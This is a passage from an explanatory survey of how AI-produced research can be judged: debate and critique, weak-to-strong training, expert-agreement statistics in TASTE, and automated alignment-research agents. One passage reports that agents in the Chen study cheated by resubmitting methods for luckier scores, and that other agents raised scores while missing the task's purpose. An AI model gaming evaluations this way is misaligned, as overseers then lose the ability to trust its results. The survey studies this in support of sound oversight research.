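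A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and letting the models argue back and forth added nothing measurable. That fits the experiments on explanations, where more persuasive text often made people accept an answer whether or not it was right. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes described flaws that weren't there. They also cite work on four oversight games, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

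### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A judge's errors matter even more if a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents research how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one.

They measured success by how much of the performance gap the training recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A strong model that reaches 70% after training on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap, a score of 0.5. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work. In the hypothetical example, that score would mean 79.4% accuracy.

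This shows that a strong model can learn to do much better than its teacher. But the researchers needed the correct labels to calculate the score and learn which of the agents' methods worked. A developer whose model produces outputs that nobody can label would not have that score.

### Judging research proposals against expert opinion

An expert's opinion is the usual substitute for a correct label on a research proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels in 60% of 92 pairs. *TASTE* estimates that another expert would match those labels 77% of the time.

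Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was highly confident in both scores after the discussion and the scores differed by at least two points.

This filtering was necessary because, before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same one of two proposals only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, the figure was 49% overall, but 68% among judgements in which the researcher was highly confident. Baig and colleagues made this comparison with researchers from the other discussion pair, so the agreement did not come from discussion partners persuading each other.

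Agreement can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, two experts each pick it with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

Agreement of 77% gives *q* ≈ 0.87, and 53% gives *q* ≈ 0.62. On these assumptions, the labels in the test are right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score only about 87%. A model that scores 60% would pick the better proposal about 64% of the time.

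However, the assumption that experts' errors are independent is doubtful. If most safety researchers overrate the same fashionable technique, they will agree with each other and be wrong. A model that rates the technique correctly will then be marked wrong. Expert labels are therefore a particularly poor reference standard for surprising outputs, which are the ones where the model and the experts disagree.

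The reasons for disagreement suggest how much better the labels could become. Baig and colleagues classified what came up in the recorded discussions:

- different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work (23%);
- different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality (21%);
- one researcher misreading the proposal (17%);
- one researcher not knowing about earlier work (9%).

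More time would reduce the misreadings. The schedule allowed about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, and a reader argued in a comment on the LessWrong post *TASTE* that this is too little time to form a considered opinion. Experiments could settle many disagreements about facts, but when two researchers value different things, there may be no fact about which proposal is better.

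The models' results are also uncertain. With 92 independent pairs, a model that chose arbitrarily would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. The study's lowest score, about 41%, falls inside that range. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had chosen arbitrarily and independently, the best would still have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's result could therefore be another case of the winner's curse. One reason to think it wasn't pure luck is that its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and rose by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

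Some of the models' errors have a known cause. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, an inconsistency that can be detected without an expert. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

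Other tests avoid expert opinion. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* notes that citations may be a flawed measure of good research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, used a separate program to carry them out, and scored the results. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

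Models can do very badly at research judgement in one test and better than experts in another. The tests measure different skills, since TASTE tests whether models can tell which problems are worth pursuing, while TasteVal gives them a fixed problem. Models in TasteVal could also learn from each experiment before designing the next. But noisy labels may explain part of the difference, because they lower the score of even an excellent judge.

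### Proposals that a measurement can settle

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), from the same month as *TASTE*, used measurements to judge AI research on safety problems. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain small models. Each attempt got about half an hour of training, and an automatic evaluator scored the result.

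A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well on 40% of a test before training and 85% afterwards, the method scored 75%, because it gained 45 of a possible 60 percentage points. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. It also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

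The best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, the lowest result, and 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task, the highest. Because the agents had been trying to raise these scores, the researchers also ran a separate test for each problem, which the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these tests. The chosen methods also did better than the untrained models on almost every problem in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

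The comparison with people is less convincing. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the agents could try about 150 methods per problem and learn from each score, while the researchers got one attempt. Chen and colleagues point this out, and add that picking the best of 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' lead.

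Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), counting only cheating that another AI system noticed. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. None of these became a method that the study reported.

The verdicts in this study were reliable because none of the judges had to understand why a method worked. But this approach could not judge a proposal about a danger that nobody has learned to measure, because the proposal would have no score. People who read the records instead may not do well. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred dense batches of changes. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions, and the agents sometimes raised their score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

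### Acting before the answer is known

Someone who can't get a reliable verdict can still limit the harm from a wrong one, for example by starting with a small, reversible trial. This works only if the small trial predicts what happens at full scale. Chen and colleagues have some direct evidence that it can, since methods their agents developed on small models also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did not test whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about late failures of this kind.

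A small trial is also likely to miss rare harms. If a new system causes serious harm once in 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses will show no harm about 90% of the time. A trial would need 3,000 uses to bring that chance down to 5%. And some harms can't be undone by switching off the system that caused them.

Another precaution is to have the AI system and the people who doubt it write down their predictions before a trial starts. A prediction that would probably fail if the proposal were wrong is much stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards. In the AlphaZero study, grandmasters similarly had to choose their moves before they saw the answers. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to describe its method and the reasons for it in writing, and nobody could change the description after the score arrived. The rule prevents rationalisation in the written record, but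 Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without it, so its effect on the quality of the verdicts is unknown.

Several checkers are better than one if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three checkers each accept 20% of wrong outputs. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of wrong outputs get past all three. But suppose instead that all three accept the same 10% of wrong outputs, and each independently accepts 11% of the rest. Each still accepts about 20% overall, but about 10% of wrong outputs get past all three, and adding more checkers of the same kind would not bring that figure below 10%.

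Researchers have tested this precaution more directly than the others, with mixed results. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted votes gave groups of people the highest accuracy after a debate. Panels of AI judges did not improve significantly, even when the panels were larger. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The opposite happened in diverse panels.
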